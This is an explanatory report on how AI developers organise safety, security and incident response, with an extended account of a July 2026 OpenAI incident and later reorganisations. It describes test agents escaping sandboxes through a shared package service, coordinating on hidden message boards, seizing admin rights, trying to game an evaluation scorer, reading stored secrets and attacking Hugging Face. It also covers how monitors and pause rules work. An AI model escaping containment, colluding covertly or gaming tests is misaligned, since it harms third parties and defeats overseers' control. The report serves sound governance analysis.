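# Where AI safety, security and incident response functions should sit inside AI developers

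## The functions and the places they can sit

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ people to keep those models from doing harm. Some assess whether a model is dangerous and try to make it less so. Others protect the company's computers, data and model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Others respond when something goes wrong. Each group needs a manager, a budget and a place on the organisation chart, and developers have made different choices about each of these. NASA, aircraft makers, banks and hospitals faced the same choices earlier, often after an accident or a scandal, and much of the evidence about the effects of these choices comes from them.

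### One warning, three kinds of work

An invented example shows how the jobs differ. An engineer at an AI developer is reading the logs of an overnight test in which a new model had to repair faulty software inside a sandbox, a sealed-off set of computers. At 3 a.m. the model found a password in a configuration file, used it to log in to a storage server outside the sandbox, and copied a file that helped with the repair. No outsider was involved, and the test is still running.

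The safety function consists of the teams that assess and reduce harm from a model's capabilities and behaviour. It includes alignment research, which tries to make models do what their developers intend. Safety staff will ask why the model used a password nobody had given it, whether it would do so again, and whether the company should release the model. The security function protects systems, data and weights from intrusion and misuse. Security staff will see a plain-text password and a hole in the sandbox, both of which a human intruder could use. Incident response is the work of detecting, sorting, containing and investigating a failure, then restoring service. Responders will be most concerned that the test is still running and that nobody knows what else the model touched.

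So one log entry creates work for all three functions. The outcome depends on escalation (passing a warning to someone with the authority to act on it) and decision rights (the recognised authority to make a given decision, such as stopping a training run or delaying a release).

### The same warning in three companies

In one company, the safety and security staff are embedded in the research division, under the managers whose models they check. The engineer goes to a safety researcher who helped build the sandbox, and within an hour the researcher understands what happened. She reports it to her manager, the head of research, who is also responsible for the model's launch date and sets her pay. He may well stop the test, but he may also conclude in good faith that the behaviour is a quirk of the set-up and that a note in the file is enough. In that case the warning goes no further, because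 she has nobody else to take it to.

Critics of bank risk management have described this weakness. Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, relays Arndorfer and Minto's argument that teams meant to check risk-takers often sit too close to the people seeking profit and pick up their attitudes. Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo, in *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, reach a similar view from three situations at an oil and gas company in which a decentralised structure contributed to the bad outcome. They propose controlling risks more centrally, further from business pressures.

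A second company has moved both teams out of research and given each its own executive, who reports to the chief executive. The teams are independent functions, which means that the unit they check does not control their budgets, leaders or findings. Here the engineer fills in a form. The safety analyst who opens it the next morning can be blunt, since nobody in research sets her bonus. But she has never used this sandbox, and research holds the logs. Schuett cites Zhivitskaya's warning that people in the analyst's position may not realise they see only what the operating teams choose to show them. The security executive's staff have the form too, and each team may assume the other is dealing with it. Schuett gives this as one way a risk ends up with no one managing it.

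The engineer may also not fill in the form at all. *Creating an Effective Safety Department*, a chapter in a field guide to accident investigation, warns that when safety has a separate department, everybody else may treat it as that department's problem and get on with operations. The chapter draws on experience of flying for an airline with a one-person safety department, an arrangement it describes as having some merit. But so small a department may know too little about what is going on, or may be unable to respond properly to an incident.

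The third company keeps a small central response team with a duty officer on call day and night, and lends it people from research, safety and security when an incident begins. The engineer phones the duty officer, who cuts the sandbox off from the network within minutes, as a written policy authorises him to do. Response policies usually specify which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment, according to *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

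Even so, the warning can go unheeded before the team starts work or after it finishes. Somebody has to declare an incident before the team can act, and people tend to write the criteria with human attackers in mind. All seven of Nelson and colleagues' examples involve an attacker, although their formal definition covers any violation of security policy. A duty officer thinking of those examples could assume the log entry came from a test that went badly and close the case. If the team does act, it disbands once the server is safe, and its members return to managers who have other work for them. They never had the authority to decide whether to release the model, and nobody may then be responsible for finding out why it used the password.

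### What "where a team sits" runs together

The three companies differ in more than the boxes on their charts. "Where a team sits" covers at least four separate arrangements:

- the daily manager, who hands out the work and usually hears a concern first;
- the budget, together with the power to set the team leader's pay and to dismiss the leader;
- access to the board of directors, and in particular whether the team's leader can speak to directors without the chief executive in the room;
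- decision rights, such as the right to pause a test or block a release.

The first two make up what is usually called a reporting line, the chain of managers who direct a team and control its budget and its leader's job. Access to the board and decision rights can follow the reporting line or be assigned separately. The safety researcher in the first company could keep her daily manager in research while an executive elsewhere set her pay. She could also have the right to halt any test for a day. Either change might keep her warning from being ignored.

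The 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people, shows how much the details of reporting lines matter. The refinery had a process safety manager, a specialist in preventing fires, leaks and explosions. According to Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion*, this specialist had no direct line to the head of the site and reported instead to the manager for health, safety and environment. That would have looked sensible on an organisation chart, but the health, safety and environment manager did not understand process safety and had little interest in learning about it. The only safety measure in that manager's incentive scheme was personal safety, which concerns injuries to individual workers, so the manager had a financial reason to focus on that instead of process safety.

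### The three lines model

Many large organisations divide these roles according to the three lines model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The first line delivers products and services and owns the risks that come with them. The second line offers expertise and support on risk, and monitors and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which tests whether the controls work and answers to the board. In the previous version of its paper on the model, the IIA stressed that the lines are roles, not departments, so one team or even one person may hold both first and second line duties. Internal audit gets the strongest protection. The board hires and fires its head, approves and resources its plan, and meets the head without management present, although a senior manager may handle the administration. The second line gets less protection. A chief risk officer,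 the executive who oversees risk across a company without running its businesses, may report directly to the board, but the IIA regarded second line roles as "never fully independent from management" because they feed into management's own decisions. The IIA's *Statements of Position* replaced that paper on 8 July 2026, but *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) finds the core structure unchanged.

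AI developers' staff do not fit neatly into these lines. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, a commentary on the new wording, observes that information security belongs at least partly to the first line because it designs and runs controls, but also provides the expert support and challenge that define the second. Safety researchers also do both kinds of work. Someone who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is running a control, and a colleague who tries to break the refusals is checking one. Schuett's sample chart for an AI company puts the head of alignment in the first line, with the other research teams. Schuett advises against giving second line duties to technical safety teams because they rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. Schuett also proposes that developers set up internal audit.

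Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. Schuett does cite a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. But its popularity is weak evidence that it works, since companies copy one another and regulators recommend it. The model is a useful vocabulary for describing who checks whom, but it would be a mistake to rely on it for more than that.

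### The stages of incident response

NIST's earlier guidance, from 2012, treated incident response as a separate job for a separate team, which usually finished within a day or two. Nelson and colleagues, whose 2025 version replaces it, say that incidents are now frequent and that recovery often takes weeks or months, so the work has to run through the whole organisation. They divide it into three stages, which rest on preparation done beforehand. In the Detect stage, staff monitor systems, analyse anything odd and declare an incident when the facts meet set criteria. In the Respond stage they confirm and rank the incident, investigate its cause and extent, contain it so that it cannot spread, and remove whatever let it happen. The Recover stage covers restoring systems from clean copies, checking that they work, declaring the incident over and writing a report on it. Lessons should travel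 as soon as somebody learns them, without waiting for that report. (NIST's vocabulary differs a little from the usage here. In the guidance "escalation" generally means adding resources or time, and "elevation" means bringing in higher management.)

In practice, the stages conflict with each other. In the invented case, the quickest way to restore service is to change the password, wipe the storage server, rebuild it from a backup and start the test again, perhaps by lunchtime. That would destroy the server's record of what the model read. If somebody also clears the sandbox, the company loses the transcript of the model's steps and the exact conditions in which it took them, and the safety team may never be able to reproduce the behaviour. But leaving everything in place for the investigators keeps the security hole open while they work.

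Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to balance quick recovery against the need to watch the attacker or investigate thoroughly, and they accept that any strategy involves trade-offs. Some responders steer an intruder into a sandbox to gather evidence. They recommend that the legal department discuss this idea first, because the delay gives the intruder time to break into other systems.

Rushing recovery can also let an incident continue or recur. Nelson and colleagues recommend fixing the root cause before a restored system goes back into use, and they warn that a superficial search for the extent of an incident may let it continue unnoticed elsewhere. In the example, a rebuilt sandbox containing another stray password would be open to a repeat of the incident. Copying the logs and disks before the rebuild would remove much of the conflict, but it would take some hours, and someone must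 have the authority to impose that delay. A product manager whose bonus depends on keeping the service running will probably weigh the delay differently from a safety researcher who needs the transcript. Nelson and colleagues note that senior leaders may reserve the decision to shut down or rebuild a critical service, so even a response team with all the necessary skills may have to wait for their approval.

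### Closeness and distance

All these arrangements involve the same trade-off between knowledge of the system and freedom to object. People who work close to a system know how it behaves, hear about problems early and have the expertise to judge them. But people further away can object more freely, because the managers they would annoy do not control their pay or careers.

Woods (2012), in *How to design a safety organization*, gives the fullest account of the problem. Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University, had advised the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and congressional staff then asked how to design a safety organisation. Woods answered that it must be independent, involved, informed and informative. An independent safety organisation challenges senior managers' assumptions. To make that possible, Woods wants funding that does not pass through headquarters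 and leaders who are appointed and held accountable outside the normal chain of command. An involved one shares in everyday decisions, such as who may waive a technical standard or what counts as an anomaly. An informed one finds out how work is really done, and an informative one uses that knowledge to direct attention and money to the weak points.

Woods acknowledges that these requirements conflict. A safety team that questions a plan throws "cold water" on it. When line managers ask how to fix the problem within their deadlines, a team that has kept its distance has nothing to offer, which Woods calls the "empty gun". Managers soon learn to bypass such a team or keep it busy counting things that do not matter. Giving the safety organisation a place in senior management does not solve this, since it can leave the organisation disconnected from operations. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated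 Assurance* (2026) makes a milder version of the point about auditors, whose independence "does not mean complete isolation".

Monteiro and colleagues and Woods both want the checkers to have some protection from production pressure, but they disagree over how much authority to centralise. Monteiro and colleagues, drawing on a single company, want more central control. Woods doubts that a single command centre is the answer and borrows from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared fisheries and irrigation water. Ostrom found that orders from above worked poorly and that several centres with overlapping authority could do better. Woods offers the comparison as an analogy, and whether safety margins behave like fish stocks is open to question.

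Woods adds a point about time. Straight after a disaster the safety organisation is bold and managers listen to it. Then the memory fades, production pressure returns and the old drift resumes. A new organisation chart drawn up in the month after an accident is therefore poor evidence that anything has changed, and a useful comparison of cases has to follow each one for some years. Five questions cover the ground:

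1. Who held the warning?
2. To whom did they report?
3. Who could stop the work?
4. What did the organisation change in its structure?
5. What happened afterwards?

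## OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI had a much larger version of the invented incident. AI agents (models that run commands and use software tools by themselves) escaped the sandboxes where OpenAI was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble three times in the seven weeks before the break-in, and each time the tests continued or soon resumed.

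Most of what outsiders know about those warnings comes from two accounts that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, a technical report on the incident and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### The tests and the shared service

The trouble began in May, while OpenAI was training several research models. Each agent had its own sandbox. OpenAI intended most agents to work alone and many to work without internet access. But the agents needed to install software packages, so they could all reach Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's internal network. Many used the same login. Some agents left notes in Artifactory that others found and answered, creating what OpenAI calls a message board. Agents also found ways to make Artifactory fetch pages from the internet for them.

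In June and July OpenAI was also measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model has to break into a program through a specified flaw. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it applies to its products. Some of the exercises may be impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board during the July incident. Most of the activity came from one research model that OpenAI never planned to release, although its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

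### The warnings in order

| Date (2026) | Warning | Who held it | How they classified it | Who did not learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board; agents on the internet without permission | An internal team that OpenAI has not named | Not disclosed | The leaders in charge of detection and response on 5 July |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network | On-call response staff | Activity from an evaluation that did not need to stop | The leaders in charge of detection and response on 5 July, at least as regards the message board |
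| 5 July | Artifactory out of service, with signs of an intruder | Incident responders and the security team | A security incident | Not disclosed; OpenAI does not mention safety staff |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a breach | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer | Another company's breach | Nobody at OpenAI yet knew that its own agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | Incident responders | A security alert, soon traced to ExploitGym | Hugging Face, until the next day |

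### An observation in late May

Agents first reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that other agents were on the internet when they should not have been. OpenAI has not disclosed what this team's job was, who managed it or what it did next.

Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that staff saw the board more than once and decided not to interfere, halt the work or tell their superiors. This conclusion goes further than the evidence. OpenAI has confirmed that the team saw the activity and that some leaders did not know about the board in July. The team may have told a manager who took it no further, or it may have written the episode up as a research finding.

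A separate discovery makes the research finding more plausible. In September 2026, four outside researchers published collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which describes about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki. The posts came from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were sharing answers to a web search exercise. The researchers think these agents were a different group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Internet addresses that the researchers link to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the agents abruptly stopped posting a day later. On 26 June, 33 such addresses visited. The researchers infer that OpenAI had found the posts and stepped in.

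In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI replied that it had considered the wiki incident a case of misalignment, similar to examples it had already made public. Misalignment means behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend. OpenAI added that AI developers lack a clear standard for reporting misalignment that does not look like a traditional security incident.

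So at least some staff at OpenAI treated agents' misuse of the internet as a finding about model behaviour. If the late-May team did the same, its warning would have gone to people who study models, and nobody would have had to tell the people who defend the network. The 33 visits to the wiki came only one day before responders found agents using an improvised message board inside OpenAI's own network, and there is no public sign that the two groups of staff shared their findings.

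### The alert of 27 June

On Saturday 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries network connections to many machines to see which respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. This diagnosis was accurate and came two weeks before the intrusion, but the on-call staff then advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

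OpenAI has not explained this advice. Most likely, the sweep seemed explained once it was traced to the agents' hacking test, because some scanning is normal in such a test. The duty officer in the invented example could make the same mistake. But the test did not explain the message board, because the agents were meant to be working alone. A researcher who knew how OpenAI had set up the evaluation would probably have seen this at once. OpenAI does not mention whether the responders consulted one.

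They also seem to have missed a worse incident from the evening before, when agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory and created accounts for themselves. OpenAI describes finding evidence of this only on 5 July.

### The outage, the rebuild and the restart

Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory, and it stopped working. An alert followed on 5 July, the Sunday of a holiday weekend. This time responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that somebody had taken administrator control. They opened a security incident, took the service offline, saved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt Artifactory was running within five and a half hours of the incident being opened. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that develops Artifactory, and on 7 July it restarted the cybersecurity evaluations.

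This was quick and competent as a response to an ordinary break-in. OpenAI's responders had identified the agents' message board eight days earlier, but according to the company's technical report, the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were still "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response."

This could have happened in several ways. The on-call staff may have described the board in a ticket that no leader read, or mentioned it to a leader who took it for a quirk of the test. Different people may also have been in charge on the two weekends. In each case, staff responding to a security alert already had the warning of 27 June, so it did not have to pass from a safety team to a security team. They only had to pass it up to their own leaders or on to the colleagues who took the next shift.

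The rebuild then made the board harder to find by clearing it, which OpenAI describes as a "side effect" of the work. Not all the messages were lost, since OpenAI had kept the old storage and has since quoted a note that an agent left on 12 May. But nobody could now come across the live board by chance, and leaders who did not know about it had no reason to search the old storage. The signs of an intruder had gone, the service worked and the known flaw was closed, so it would have been reasonable to think the incident was over.

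The rebuild also did nothing about the models. The research model had been in training while the board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI later found that, during one of the training runs behind this model, agents probed their surroundings increasingly often and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. In some cases the training process had rewarded agents that succeeded this way. The responders did not know about this behaviour when they fixed the software flaw.

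Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, and that afternoon they set up a new message board by a different method. Someone who knew about the old board might have asked on 6 July whether the same model would build another. Safety researchers are the most likely to ask that, and OpenAI concedes that nobody yet understood what the board meant for containment or alignment.

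### The intrusion and its discovery

At OpenAI's request, two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later reconstructed the agents' behaviour. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

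Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not notice. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data had been affected. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were behind the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

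The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, when the monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials connected with Artifactory. Agents were already breaking into OpenAI's internal systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

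On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation of the same incident. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. By 25 July it had locked away the research model's weights and stopped all training and use of it.

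The three alerts that reached responders all came on a weekend, which may help explain why information failed to pass from one group to the next. None of the published accounts discusses how many people were on duty or how senior they were.

### How far outsiders have checked this account

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and read transcripts that no outsider had seen. Their report is the best source on what the agents did, but it contains very little about what employees did because the agreement with OpenAI ruled that out. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the observation in late May, and nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. The review also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation process and its planned remedies. None of the seven questions they agreed to answer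 concerns which employees knew about the board. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was not their job.

The reviewers disclose that METR took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The reviewers state that, apart from redactions they describe, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that concern about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of their editing decisions.

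In its first notice of the incident, published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) promised a review with external advisers, overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of its parent foundation's board. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped confirm the main findings, but it had been retained to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers. OpenAI had good reasons to involve lawyers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in the week the report came out, and that attorneys general in other states had asked it to preserve documents.

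The only detailed account of who knew what comes from the company under investigation, and it is carefully worded. In the technical report, early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response, while in the post published the same day, they "should have". In that post, the company also admits that weak escalation contributed to the incident. Mowshowitz complains that the technical report contains none of the employees' reasoning. This is the most serious gap for anyone trying to learn from the organisational failure.

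### Four explanations

Some of the evidence points to the separation of functions as a problem. One team saw models misbehaving in May and another saw a network alert in June, but the leaders who restarted the tests knew of neither. OpenAI concludes that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams. This is a fair explanation of what may have happened to the late-May warning, but it does not explain well why, after 27 June, responders knew about the board and their own leaders apparently did not. OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations in July 2026, but that kind of merger would not have helped incident responders get a message to their leaders.

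Many security specialists blame weak isolation. A panellist at an event held by SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, argued that the model had not gone rogue and that the incident was a failure of testing and containment, which engineers and managers can fix. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam quoted by Governance Intelligence, makes the related point that people decided to switch off the safeguards. OpenAI says that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. But it had given the agents a shared service and a shared login, even though they were meant to be isolated. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models hacked real systems during testing, which suggests that one company's organisational structure was not the main reason agents could get out.

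Poor isolation probably best explains the escape. If the sandbox had held, the late-May warning would have been an interesting note about model behaviour. But poor isolation does not explain why OpenAI carried on after learning that the sandbox leaked. From 27 June the responders knew that agents were moving around the network through Artifactory, and on 5 July they knew that somebody had taken it over.

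Others blame the judgement of the people on duty. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), published by the security advisory firm IANS, Jake Williams argues that the security team clearly knew agents were exploiting Artifactory and still did not add monitoring to catch the next attempt. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". His criticism of the missing monitoring is hard to answer, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the whole incident. The on-call staff made their decision on a Saturday, about a test designed to produce attacks, and apparently without a written rule covering agents that communicate in secret. Eight days later, a larger group with much stronger evidence took longer over the problem and still restarted the tests. Since different people made similar mistakes, the procedure was more likely at fault.

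Forlini emphasises a lack of monitoring as the explanation, and OpenAI has acted on this explanation more fully than on any other. Before the incident, OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI used them on many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI claims that its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

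That claim may well be true, but OpenAI tested it after the event, and after tuning a monitor during the investigation to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. Nobody outside the company has published a check. A day would have been enough time to stop the runs, but OpenAI's staff already had two weeks' warning from the 27 June alert and more than six weeks' from the late-May observation. The June alert caught the agents' behaviour, and a correct diagnosis followed. A page on 10 July would have helped only if the person who received it had reacted differently from the person on call in June.

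Better monitoring could make that more likely. A port sweep looks like routine hacking-test activity, but a transcript in which agents discuss using leaked credentials against another company is much harder to explain away. Someone still has to know what to do with the alert. On the evidence available, the most important organisational failure was that no rule required anyone to pass on news of the board or find out what it meant before the tests continued. Whether safety and security shared a manager probably mattered less.

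### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's organisational remedies deal with this directly. It is adding a procedure for misalignment to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with four parts:

- severity levels that determine which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents;
- a route for sorting and escalating such behaviour, whether an automated monitor or an employee spots it;
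- a list of the teams that must take part in a response, among them safety and security;
- decision rights for pausing or ending the activity, isolating systems, notifying outsiders and approving a restart.

IANS's advisers similarly recommended clear thresholds for when an agent's behaviour counts as an incident, and a set procedure for isolating the agent and investigating before anyone restores its access.

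The new monitoring system is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. The most serious alerts page people at any hour, and anyone paged may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on tools to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

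The pause rule is the most interesting of these changes because it reverses the default. On 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody thought there was a good enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, it would have stopped unless somebody could show that the alert was wrong. The authority to stop a run would have made little difference by itself that day, since the on-call staff did not think stopping was necessary. Responders took Artifactory offline on 5 July and halted the evaluations on 19 July, so they seem to have had enough authority once they believed the problem was serious.

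OpenAI has not published enough detail to show whether the rule would have worked in June. As described, it applies to alerts from the chain-of-thought monitors, but the alert of 27 June came from a network security tool. The new severity levels should also cover security signals, but OpenAI was still developing them in August. "False positive" also needs a definition, because a tired responder could decide that a port sweep from a hacking test is one, since the test explains it. That would be harder to justify with unauthorised coordination on the list of triggers, provided that the responder had noticed the coordination and knew the list.

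A rule like this also has a drawback if the monitors raise many false alarms, because researchers will lose experiments and responders will come under pressure to dismiss alerts quickly. The people who want the work to continue will often be the ones who best understand the system, so it matters who settles a disagreement at the end of the 30 minutes. OpenAI has promised to make clear who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, but it has not named the roles. Who can approve a restart deserves as much attention as who can stop a run, because the intrusion followed a restart that somebody approved without knowing about the message board.

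After the intrusion, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to release. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment work. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and Axios reported that the company was delaying the release of its next model, Astra. OpenAI made these decisions while alarmed, in the weeks after an incident, so they are a weak guide to how the new rules will work in a quieter year.

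According to the technical report, a separate review of how OpenAI responds to alignment incidents was still under way. OpenAI does not appear to have published the results. The closest publication since then is *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI released on 16 September with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The framework covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses such cases. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also introducing a new process for raising safety issues internally. That process could give a team like the one in late May somewhere to send its warning, though OpenAI has not publicly explained where the original warning went.

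## OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to 2026

The merger of safety and research in July 2026 followed several similar changes. OpenAI reorganised its safety staff about six times between late 2023 and the week of the Hugging Face intrusion, then made another change, still in dispute, at the end of July 2026. To work out who can stop dangerous work, it is more useful to ask whether a leader, a budget, a group of people or the authority to make a decision moved than to track the team closures and resignations that headlines tended to focus on.

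| Date | Change | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Three teams replace the trust and safety division | Leadership, now split three ways |
| May 2024 | End of the Superalignment team | Both leaders left the company; some staff went to other groups |
| October 2024 | End of the AGI Readiness team | The leader left the company |
| April 2025 | Head of Preparedness steps down | Governance of safety, to a committee of senior staff |
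| February 2026 | End of the Mission Alignment team | Six or seven people, to other roles |
| July 2026 | Safety teams join research under one vice president | The reporting line and the head of safety systems |
| End of July 2026 | Preparedness work divided by subject | Responsibility for each kind of risk |

OpenAI does not publish budgets for these teams, so the table contains little information about funding. As far as outsiders can tell, none of the teams listed ever had the power to stop a training run or a release. That power has stayed with the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a board committee has shared some of it since 2024.

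### Teams that came and went

Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023. According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), a short item in The Verge, the company gave up looking for a successor and replaced his division with three teams. Safety Systems would work on releasing models safely, Superalignment would study how to align AI smarter than people, and Preparedness would assess how dangerous new models were.

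Superalignment had the strongest claim on resources. OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, and its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, less than a year after creating it, and moved some of its members to other groups, as Bajwa and Sriram reported for Reuters. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The Verge reported another of his complaints in *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. The team had no veto, but its leaders were senior enough to argue for a large share of computing power, and OpenAI's safety staff lost both of them.

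AGI Readiness, a smaller team, advised on how well OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. OpenAI dissolved it in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. By then the company had formed another small group, Mission Alignment, under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI later disbanded this group too, and its six or seven members moved to other roles, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist" and resigned five months later, as Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* reports. The two closures probably did not change who could hold back a model.

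Resignations may have mattered more than reorganisations. Goldman (2024) reports in *Exodus at OpenAI* that, by one former researcher's estimate, the number of staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024. If that is right, a loss that large would weaken a safety function wherever it sat in the company.

Preparedness outlasted the other specialist teams. Its head stepped down in the spring of 2025, and OpenAI consolidated safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. OpenAI hired a new head of Preparedness early in 2026. In May it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. The framework lists the head of Safety Systems, the head of Preparedness and the CISO (the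 executive responsible for security) as separate posts, and describes separate response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity incidents. A few weeks later, OpenAI's on-call staff were looking at agents whose behaviour could have fallen under either plan.

### The memo of July 2026

On Friday 10 July 2026, Zeff, a reporter at Wired, described a memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, the vice president of research and head of alignment, would become vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain would take over as interim head, reporting to Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a critical commentary on the change.

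The memo therefore moved a leader and a reporting line, but the reported parts of it do not change any decision rights. Zeff gives the new reporting line but not the old one, which makes it harder to judge how big the change was. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts it as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. If that is right, the safety teams had limited independence from research even before the memo.

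Other experienced people left around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, whose departure became public in August. A new reporting line tends to work badly at first if many of the people on it are new to their jobs, and OpenAI was making this change during its most serious safety incident.

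### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Existing teams had taken over its work, with different groups handling areas such as cybersecurity and biology, according to the summary in CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

OpenAI denied this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, a technology news site. The spokesperson said the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". Constantin (2026) added the denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, an article based on the original report, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

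Both accounts say that OpenAI divided the work by subject and gave each subject to a senior person, and neither says the work is ending. They disagree about whether the people doing it still make up a team called Preparedness. OpenAI's statement does not settle this, since three leaders with the same manager could be running one team with three branches or three separate teams. The statement also doesn't mention the head of Preparedness, a post that still existed when the July memo became public, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

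CTech quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defending the restructuring as a "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". The company therefore seems to have made a substantial change.

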